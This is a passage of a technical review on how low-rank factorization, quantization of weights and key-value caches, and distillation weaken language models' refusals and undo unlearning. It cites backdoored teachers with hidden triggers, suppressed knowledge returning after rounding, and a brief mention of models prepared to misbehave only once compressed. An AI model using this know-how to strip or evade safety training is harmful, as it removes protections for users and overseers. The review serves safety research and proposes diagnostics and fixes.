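A related technique simplifies whole matrices instead of deleting single weights. Low-rank factorization uses singular value decomposition to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and keeps only the strongest $r$ of them:

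$$W \approx U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

An $n$ by $m$ matrix $W$ holds $nm$ numbers, while a compressed version that keeps $r$ patterns can be stored in $r(n+m)$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 1,024 patterns halves the storage.

Basic factorization keeps the strongest patterns in a matrix, regardless of how often the model uses them, much as magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. Wei and colleagues made Llama-2 unsafe by deleting a few chosen patterns from its matrices, so refusal can depend on a small number of them. Basic factorization would remove those patterns only if they were weak compared with the rest.

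The evidence on safety is indirect. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) compressed Llama-2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B with three factorization methods. The Llama model was the base version, so it had no safety training to lose. The compressed models were worse at judging whether an action was morally wrong, but recovered some of this ability when the prompt included examples. They were also more likely to reveal personal information from earlier in a conversation.

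Asante and colleagues report that compression generally made the models more robust to adversarial text. They measured robustness by the drop in classification accuracy between clean and altered inputs. A model that does worse on clean inputs after compression has less accuracy to lose, and one that guesses at random would look perfectly robust, so this result is weak evidence of resistance to harmful requests.

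### Rare and difficult cases

Researchers knew before chat models that pruning can hurt a few cases badly while hardly affecting the average. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 separate image classifiers at each level of pruning to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, though the losses were larger. Pruning 90% of the weights affected 637 classes, compared with 119 to 144 for storing the weights in 8 bits.

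They then picked out the images that pruned and unpruned models usually classified differently. Even the unpruned models got only about 40% of these right. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in older language models that classify text. The damage fell mainly on longer and more complex texts, regardless of how common their class was, which suggests that difficulty matters more than rarity.

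If refusal works the same way, pruning should affect disguised harmful requests before obvious ones. Chhabra and Khalili's Wanda results fit that prediction. Pruning on ordinary text raised attack success on plain requests by one point in Llama-2 and three in Llama-3. With an adversarial suffix added, the increases were 15 and 12 points. Hasan's lightly pruned Llama-2 does not fit the prediction, because it got better at refusing disguised requests.

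## Quantization: how rounding can weaken refusal

Pruning removes some of a model's weights, while quantization rounds nearly all of them, changing each by a small amount. According to an influential argument, this rounding may erase what fine-tuning added, including the model's refusals, because fine-tuning also changes most weights only slightly.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method splits the weights into groups and rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write it as

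$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the step, the distance between neighboring grid points. The largest weight in the group sets the step. If that weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits.

Suppose safety training moves a weight in this group from 0.32 to 0.34. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change vanishes. If training moves the weight to 0.36 instead, it rounds to 0.4, and the change grows from 0.04 to 0.1. At 8 bits, 0.32 and 0.34 round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so nearly all of the change survives.

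GPTQ and AWQ both use calibration data to reduce the error that rounding causes. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's outputs on the calibration data close to the originals. If it rounds one weight up, for example, it can lower another whose input tends to be active at the same time. SparseGPT compensates for deleted weights in much the same way.

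AWQ finds the inputs that are largest on the calibration data. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights applied to those inputs by a factor, and it divides the inputs by the same factor to compensate. In the illustration, rounding 0.34 to 0.3 causes an error of 0.04. If the weight is first doubled to 0.68, it rounds to 0.7. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.35, so the error is only 0.01. Doubling a weight halves its error on average, as long as the largest weight in the group, which sets the rounding step, doesn't increase.

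Like Wanda, both methods fail to account for inputs that are active only on harmful requests. But the consequences should be milder than with pruning, which removes a misjudged weight entirely, whereas plain rounding moves it by at most half a step. Rounding can still remove a weight that is close to zero.

### Forgotten text that comes back

The best-known evidence that rounding can undo training comes from machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books. Zhang and colleagues started with models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They applied two unlearning objectives that make a model less likely to produce the material. They tested each objective alone and with each of two penalties that protect the model's knowledge of related material, for six methods in all.

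They then rounded the models and measured how closely each could continue passages from the material. The table shows some of the scores for the novels, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, first penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, second penalty | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
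| Negative preference optimization, second penalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Models trained to unlearn with a penalty retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as plain rounding. Rounding can't teach a model the text of Harry Potter, so the unlearning methods must have suppressed the text rather than erased it.

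The 4-bit models also got better at answering questions about material they were supposed to keep. For gradient ascent with the first penalty, the score on these questions rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits. Rounding seems to have moved the model back toward the original, which undid both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues blame how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, at least ten times lower than in ordinary training, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The original and unlearned weights are then so close that quantization rounds most pairs to the same value.

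Later studies found that recovery depends on the method and the material. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training small adapters (extra matrices whose output is added to that of the frozen weights). Rounding the adapters to 4 bits raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% for another method. Merging the adapters into the model and storing everything in NF4, a popular 4-bit format, did not bring the material back.

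Khan and Sohel's figures cast doubt on their further claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless. Three of the methods failed to make the model forget, leaving accuracy at 58% to 64% before rounding. Accuracy was still 56% to 61% after 4-bit rounding but fell to zero after 8-bit rounding. Finer rounding should not destroy knowledge that coarser rounding preserves, so their simulated 8-bit rounding probably damaged the models in some other way.

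*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark that uses 4-bit rounding as a stress test, found no distinctive rise in its text-overlap score after rounding. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found models much less stable when they had unlearned particular texts than when they had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Unlearning hazardous knowledge is closer to the aims of safety training. Forgetting also survives rounding better with some newer methods. It mostly persisted at 8 and 4 bits with *KUDA* (2026). With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for continuing news articles by only 4.7 points.

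Other researchers have tried to make unlearning survive rounding by changing the weights more. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the modules most relevant to the forgotten material. For gradient ascent with the first penalty, this cut the 4-bit score for continuing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also cut the score on related material from 51.3 to 35.5. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with a higher learning rate and merged them into the model before rounding. In the best case, the 4-bit model's score on material it was meant to keep rose from 50.2 to 58.1.

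*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) sets a minimum size for each weight change, while *QUAIL* (2026) requires a minimum difference between the outputs of the original and unlearned models. Khan and Sohel simulated 4-bit rounding during unlearning. Their model got only 4.4% of the questions it was meant to forget right at 4 bits, but it also got only 4.7% right on the material it was meant to remember.

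### Why small changes usually survive rounding

A weight change smaller than the rounding step can still show up after rounding. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.349 has to move by only a little over 0.001 to round to 0.4 instead of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the step to show up, which is too strict.

Suppose that many weights lie evenly between grid points 0.1 apart, and that training raises each of them by 0.02. One in five crosses a rounding boundary and moves by 0.1, while the other four stay where they were. The average change is still 0.02. In general, a weight that moves by $\delta$, where $\delta$ is smaller than the step, has a probability of $\delta/\Delta$ of crossing a boundary, so

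$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(w+\delta) - Q(w)\right] = \frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta = \delta$$

Rounding replaces a small change to every weight with a large change to a few. This adds noise, but the noise matters less as the number of weights grows. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, estimate the ratio of signal to noise as $\sqrt{d\,\delta/\Delta}$ for $d$ weights that contribute equally, where $\delta$ is the change to each weight and $\Delta$ is the rounding step. If a million weights each move by a hundredth of a step, about 10,000 of them cross a rounding boundary, give or take 100, so the total change is accurate to about 1%.

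*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes a measure that does not capture this effect: the share of weights that moved by at least half a quantization step. The million weights in the example would score zero, even though rounding preserves almost all of their combined change.

If small changes usually survive, the forgotten text must have come back for another reason. Yuan and Yuan trace much of the problem to the training software. They checked seven public code repositories for unlearning, including the one Zhang and colleagues used. When training on one graphics processor, five store the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, by default and round to it after every step.

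Bfloat16 has finer spacing for smaller numbers. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases a training step of 0.00001, however often training repeats it. Near 0.001, the spacing is about 0.000008, so the same step changes the weight. In Yuan and Yuan's tests of the widely used code, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed, and nearly all the changes were in weights within about 0.004 of zero.

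A 4-bit grid works worst for weights near zero. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step is 0.01 and everything between −0.005 and 0.005 rounds to zero. The changed weights all lie inside this interval, too far from its edges to cross, rather than being spread evenly between grid points. Rounding therefore erases the changes instead of averaging them out.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan switched the training code to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average stays correct. With a step of 0.1, it would turn 0.32 into 0.3 four times out of five and into 0.4 otherwise. After being trained on the news articles and rounded to FP4, a 4-bit format, the model scored 30.2 for continuing the articles when training had used ordinary rounding and 0.09 when it had used stochastic rounding.

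That comparison is too favorable, since training had pushed both kinds of model far beyond the intended forgetting. When Yuan and Yuan stopped training earlier, FP4 brought back an average of 24.9 points over three runs in models trained with ordinary rounding, and 2.1 in models trained with stochastic rounding. The size of the changes also mattered, so frozen weights are only part of the explanation. In tests on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, 4-bit rounding caused no severe recovery, even in models trained with ordinary rounding.

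Safety training could be erased in the same way if it left most weights unchanged. In a small test, Yuan and Yuan fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on refusals and found the same kind of loss under FP4 and under 20% pruning. It is harder to tell whether developers' own safety training leaves most weights unchanged. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares released models with the versions that preceded them. OLMo's DPO and reinforcement learning stages changed the weights by less than 0.5% in overall size and left 39% and 52% of them, respectively, exactly as they were. In Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 12.7%, and only 1.5% of the weights stayed the same.

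A weight that is unchanged in a released model may still have changed during training. A developer may keep more precise weights throughout training and round only the finished model to 16 bits. Small changes would then survive on average, for the same reason that they survive rounding to a coarser grid.

### When noise is enough

Refusal can weaken even if everything safety training added survives, because rounding also disturbs the rest of the model. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, illustrate this with a harmless preference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences generated by a copy of the model instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, yet the trained models gave "panda" as their favorite animal with a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with about 17% for control models.

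Masud and Shefa then rounded the models with HQQ and NF4, two 4-bit methods whose errors were almost the same size. More than 99% of the fine-tuning change survived along its original direction, as expected from the averaging argument. But the probability of "panda" rose to 61–67% with HQQ and fell to 28–30% with NF4, while the controls hardly changed. Shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights could push the probability as low as 25% or as high as 77%, so the arrangement of the errors mattered as well as their size.

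Refusal may be more stable than this, because developers train models on explicit refusals. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly mentioned pandas, quantizing them with HQQ or NF4 changed the preference by at most about two percentage points. That training took 9 steps instead of 342 and probably changed the weights less, so the difference may not come from the explicit wording. The experiment also covers only one model and one preference, with two training runs per condition.

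Rounding noise can turn a refusal into a useful harmful answer only if it pushes the model toward complying with that request, exceeds the model's safety margin, and does not damage the parts of the model that write the answer. Noise with no consistent direction should change some borderline refusals to compliance and some borderline compliance to refusals, without changing the response to clear-cut requests. A large, one-sided loss of refusals requires errors that consistently weaken the refusal signal or distort how the model interprets the request.

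Quantization may weaken refusal even when it preserves the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili found that this direction hardly changed in their quantized models. Masud and Shefa found that quantizing with HQQ noticeably changed their model's answers, even though it left the direction that fine-tuning had added to the activations largely intact.

All of this concerns accidental damage, but someone can also deliberately prepare a model so that it behaves well until a user compresses it.

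### Rounding the key-value cache

Operators can also leave the weights unchanged and round only the key-value cache, where a model stores information about earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. The tests used 1,894 prompts: 903 harmful or adversarial requests, 450 safe and unsafe prompts that test for over-refusal, and 541 that test instruction following.

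Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance, as judged by a classifier. They compared it with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The table shows results on 520 harmful requests, with arrows from the result for the 16-bit cache to the result for the rounded one.

| Model | Cache bits | Requests refused | Refusals that became compliance | Perplexity |
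|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% | 5.30 → 6.66 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% | 6.86 → 62.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% | 6.43 → 30.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% | 7.73 → 11.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 2,589 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
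| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4 | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% | 3.71 → 4.09 |

No single precision was safe for every model. At 4 bits, eight of the eleven models lost less than 6% of their refusals, while Qwen-2.5-7B lost nearly all of them. Putting up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before the request did not consistently increase the losses.

Xu and colleagues emphasize Mistral-7B, which after rounding complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03, so an operator monitoring perplexity would not have noticed the change. But the model's overall refusal rate hardly moved, because about 50 requests went from refusal to compliance and about 44 went the other way. Noise without a consistent direction should produce this pattern. Rounding changed which requests Mistral refused, but the result does not show that the model became much less safe.

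The most drastic losses are hard to interpret for a different reason. With a perplexity of 44,985, Qwen-2.5-7B could barely predict ordinary text, and its success rate at following precise instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. It also refused 97% of the safe prompts, up from 5%. A model that refuses harmless requests and accepts harmful ones may be producing text that the classifier cannot sort properly. Two people, told to count gibberish as refusal, checked 200 responses from four of the models, and their agreed labels matched the classifier's 94% of the time. This makes a simple labeling error less likely, but doesn't show that Qwen's harmful answers were as good as before.

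Yi-1.5-9B provides better evidence that refusal can fail before general ability does. At 3 bits, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 17 percentage points, while its perplexity rose by about a quarter. It refused safe prompts no more often than before. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to nearly five times its original value, and it refused slightly more often.

Less drastic 8-bit rounding of the cache can also weaken refusal, but how much depends on the number format. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 harmful requests in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, using two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Of the 99 requests the model originally refused, it complied with 7 under one format and 30 under the other. In their simulation, evenly spaced 8-bit rounding had changed only 0.2% of refusals. The worse format uses most of its bits to cover a wide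 range of sizes, which leaves only two for precision.

#### Outlier channels

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to how rounding treats channels, the individual numbers that make up each stored key or value. A few outlier channels vary far more than the rest. If all the channels in a layer share one grid, the outliers determine its step size. Suppose an outlier ranges from −15 to 15 and a channel that matters for refusal ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. With 15 steps of size 2 and a grid point at zero, every value in the second channel rounds to zero. With its own 15-step grid, the second channel would have a step size of about 0.07 and keep most of its information.

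The typical squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the step. Giving every channel its own grid therefore reduces the error in the safety-relevant channels $S$ by the fraction

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

where $R$ is the widest range of any channel and $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the safety-relevant ones. The fraction is close to one if those channels are narrow, and close to zero if they are themselves the outliers.

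This leads to a diagnostic called per-channel reduction (PCR). First, the tester rounds the cache of one layer at a time, using at least 50 prompts, to find the layer where rounding flips the most refusals. The tester then compares two ways of rounding that layer, usually with just 20 prompts:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with a separate grid for each channel}}{\text{flip rate with one shared grid}}$$

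Separate grids cut the flip rate in Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer from 34.2% to about 8%, which gave the model a PCR of 76.9%. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

Xu and colleagues describe three ways for refusal to fail:

- **Outliers crush the safety signal.** The safety-relevant channels are narrow, so PCR is high and finer grids help. Gemma-2-9B, with a PCR of 100%, is the clearest case.
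- **The outliers carry the safety signal.** PCR is low and finer grids do not help, so the operator should keep the affected layers at 16 bits.
- **The damage is spread over many layers.** Each layer contributes a little, so repairing one is not enough. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding any one of 33 of the 48 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals.

The second category is so far only theoretical. Xu and colleagues define low PCR as below 30%, but no model they tested scored below 50%. It is also unclear why refusal would be fragile in such a model, since an outlier channel uses the full width of the grid and so has the smallest rounding error relative to its range.

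Fixes chosen using the diagnostic worked well, as the table shows. A finer grid here means a separate grid for each group of 64 channels.

| Model | Cache bits | PCR | Fix | Flipped refusals | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 54.5% | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 100% | Finer grids | 91.8% → 2.7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 87.5% | Finer grids | 51.6% → 7.6% | 3% |
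| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 50.0% | Finer grids | 19.9% → 5.4% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 76.9% | Finer grids | 15.2% → 7.3% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% | 47% |

The diagnostic also picked an effective fix for a version of OLMo 2 that was not used to develop it. However, its rules were not strictly followed for Yi. For a model with Yi's PCR, the written procedure calls for both using finer grids and keeping the most sensitive layer at 16 bits, but Yi received only the finer grids.

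Finer grids and 16-bit layers reduce rounding error for everything the model does, so their success also does not prove that safety has a special place in the cache. KIVI, an existing cache method not designed for safety, cut Qwen's flipped refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few directions that carry far less energy than average, which would make it 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than perplexity suggests. But Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals while its perplexity rose fivefold, which suggests that their explanation does not hold for every model.

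In eight of nine models, rounding only the keys caused at least three quarters of the damage. Keys determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, while values determine what it copies from them. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that flattening a safety head's attention could weaken refusal much more than shrinking its output.

### Models released in low precision

Rounding is least likely to undo safety training when the developer trains the model with the rounding in place. Quantization-aware training usually keeps a precise copy of the weights. At each step, the model answers with rounded weights, and the training program applies the correction to the precise copy, so small corrections can accumulate. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, a weight might move from 0.340 to 0.346 and then to 0.352, which changes its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4. If rounding weakens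 a refusal that the training data covers, the error affects the training score and later steps can correct it.

Kimi K3 was released with 4-bit weights, so a safety test of those weights covers the model that people download. A test of a 16-bit model is weaker evidence about a 4-bit version that someone makes later. Distillation with rounding applied during the process, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, still produces a new model that needs its own safety test.

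Even a model released at 4 bits may not run exactly as its developer tested it. A user can convert the weights to a smaller format, and a hosting company can round the key-value cache without changing the weights.

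## Distillation: what the student model does and does not inherit

Because a distilled student has its own weights, it refuses harmful requests only if it did so beforehand or learned to during distillation.

### What the training signal contains

The simplest method needs only text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains to reproduce the answers. A developer who can also read the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them at every token, usually by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence

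$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ after the same text. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token. Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's activations.

The teacher's output probabilities give the student more information than sampled text does. Suppose a teacher starts its answer to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time, "Here" 9% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time. A sampled answer will rarely show the student a refusal, whereas the probabilities include that 1% every time. But both cover only the prompts chosen for training, so if none of them asks for anything harmful, the student gets no direct training in refusing harmful requests.

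Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared students trained on a teacher's text with students trained on its output probabilities. They gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a backdoor, in this case a hidden rule to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. Students trained on the text refused at most 3%, while those trained on the probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5%.

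Those figures are for the trigger that transferred best, a combination of common words such as "name" and "many". Its words also appear individually in ordinary prompts, where they may have slightly raised the teacher's probability of refusing. Ordinary refusal might have a similar effect on the teacher's probabilities, since harmless prompts also contain words like "kill".

### Where the student starts

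A student that starts with random weights gets all of its behavior from distillation. A pruned copy of the teacher keeps most of the teacher's weights, so distillation mainly repairs the damage from pruning. Those weights may still include abilities that safety training suppressed. A student that has had its own safety training already refuses some requests, and distillation can overwrite that behavior.

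A drop in refusals therefore removes a safeguard only if the model can write harmful answers, since otherwise there is nothing for refusal to suppress. Many students are closer to having this ability than to lacking it, because they have been through pretraining and can already write about most subjects.

### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger models in the same families. The students had already been safety-trained. The distillation prompts were again the harmless Dolly instructions, and one version of each student trained on them with the usual chat markers, while another trained on them as plain text. The table shows attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests, with the markers used in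 every test.

| Student | Test | Before | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

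Chat markers made the loss of safety worse in every row. They also made distillation more effective, with students scoring 29 to 30 on ordinary instructions, compared with 24 to 25 after training on plain text. The plain-text students also became less safe when tested without markers, with attack success rates on SORRY-Bench rising from 20–45% before distillation to 41–58% after.

Much of this damage occurs even without a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the students on Dolly's reference answers with chat markers and no teacher, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly higher than with distillation. But Llama's rate on HarmBench was lower without a teacher, at 22.5% compared with 39.8%.

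The researchers also gave the teacher one prompt format and the student the other. Attack success then rose by less than three points in Llama and Gemma. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but the two mismatched arrangements differed by no more than two points, and the large losses occurred only when the formats matched. A mismatch may make the teacher's probabilities harder for the student to learn from, which would protect refusal by weakening the distillation.

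Training with chat markers also changed the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, but stayed at 0.97 or more after plain-text training. This change can't explain every loss of refusals, because Llama's attack success on HarmBench more than doubled after plain-text training even though its refusal direction hardly changed.

### Teaching refusal directly

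An obvious remedy is to include harmful requests, so that the teacher demonstrates refusal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher and about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on its answers, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

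Jailbreak success rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% in Llama-3-8B, but that increase was not statistically significant across repeated runs. All three students lost 5 to 8 percentage points on grade-school mathematics.

The teacher's answers may partly explain the damage. Another language model classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive topic without giving harmful help. A student could learn from the boundary answers to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher stops. Removing these answers reduced or even reversed the damage, although the loss in mathematics remained. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students amplify the teacher's own weaknesses, but the teacher's 3.1% failure rate is weak evidence for that.

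Distillation can strengthen refusal when the training signal is more consistent. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a copy of the student. The student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moved its probabilities toward the teacher's on only 50 tokens associated with refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate on seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss in average ability. In Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, so the student could learn to over-refuse, but Qwen's win rate on general instructions fell only from 96% to 94%.

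### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

DeepSeek trained its distilled R1 models on text alone. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, instead of running reinforcement learning on the small models.

The 70B student gives the clearest comparison, because it started from Llama 3.3 70B, which already had safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both models and the teacher. The table shows the share of safe responses to unsafe tasks.

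| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled student | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of harmful requests | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On two of the tests, the student was less safe than both Llama, the model it started from, and R1, its teacher, so it did not just copy R1's standards. On requests that both Llama and the student answered unsafely, two automated raters judged the student's answers more helpful. A model that had only been damaged would have given worse answers. The student also fully refused more harmless prompts than Llama did (4.4% compared with 2.4%), so it did not become more permissive on every kind of request, though the difference is only five prompts.

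It is less clear what distillation removed from the smaller students. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that the 7B Qwen student gave harmful responses to 30.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 14.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But that student was built from a mathematics version of Qwen, not from the general chat model. If a student started from a pretrained model without safety training, a gap like this would show that R1's samples taught it less refusal than the original developer's training would have, not that distillation removed refusals it already had. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, report a larger gap on adversarial prompts, with safety scores of 80% for ordinary chat models and 20% for distilled ones.

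Results in Chinese are mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with chat models from the same families. Four students were worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, and two were better. When asked risky questions directly, four of the six gave harmful answers less often than their counterparts. Refusal rates differed by less than five points in every pair.

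The way these students refuse may make them fragile. In the 8B Llama student, the first sentence of the reasoning can decide whether the model refuses, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports similar patterns in the 7B Qwen student. The paper suggests that students may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. The students probably kept the ability to refuse, since Yin and colleagues restored most refusals in the same two models with only 700 training examples.

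### A student without the hidden ability

Distillation can also produce a student that lacks what the teacher suppresses. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean. As an ideal comparison, they trained another model on only the English.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities. One started as the bilingual model, and the other started with random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like their teacher. But when the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started as the bilingual model relearned it much faster. The random-weight student learned it at about the same speed as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication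 and division were the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

This is strong evidence of suppression. All three models behaved alike before the retraining, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from something its weights retained but its outputs no longer showed. If Korean were simply easy to learn, the other two models would have learned it just as fast.

Distillation can make an unwanted skill harder to relearn even when the teacher is imperfect. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues suppressed the skill with one of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights. The student relearned the skill more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smallest when unlearning had worked poorly in the teacher.

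Training from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried distilling into a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original weights is lost. More damage to the weights made relearning slower, but repairing them took more computation. At its strongest, the method produced models that resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

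The damaged copy is also the closest evidence on how a pruned student would behave. Slight damage ($\alpha = 0.2$) noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but it took an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 to do the same for arithmetic. Distilling into a lightly pruned copy could therefore leave much of a suppressed ability in place. The comparison is loose, because the damage alters every weight while pruning removes selected ones.

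The advantage was less clear in a realistic test on Gemma-2-2B's hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Distillation again slowed relearning, but it lowered a general-knowledge score by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little training, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Hazardous knowledge may also be harder to keep out of the student than Korean, because Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers draw on the same factual knowledge as ordinary ones.

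### Traits that pass through unrelated data

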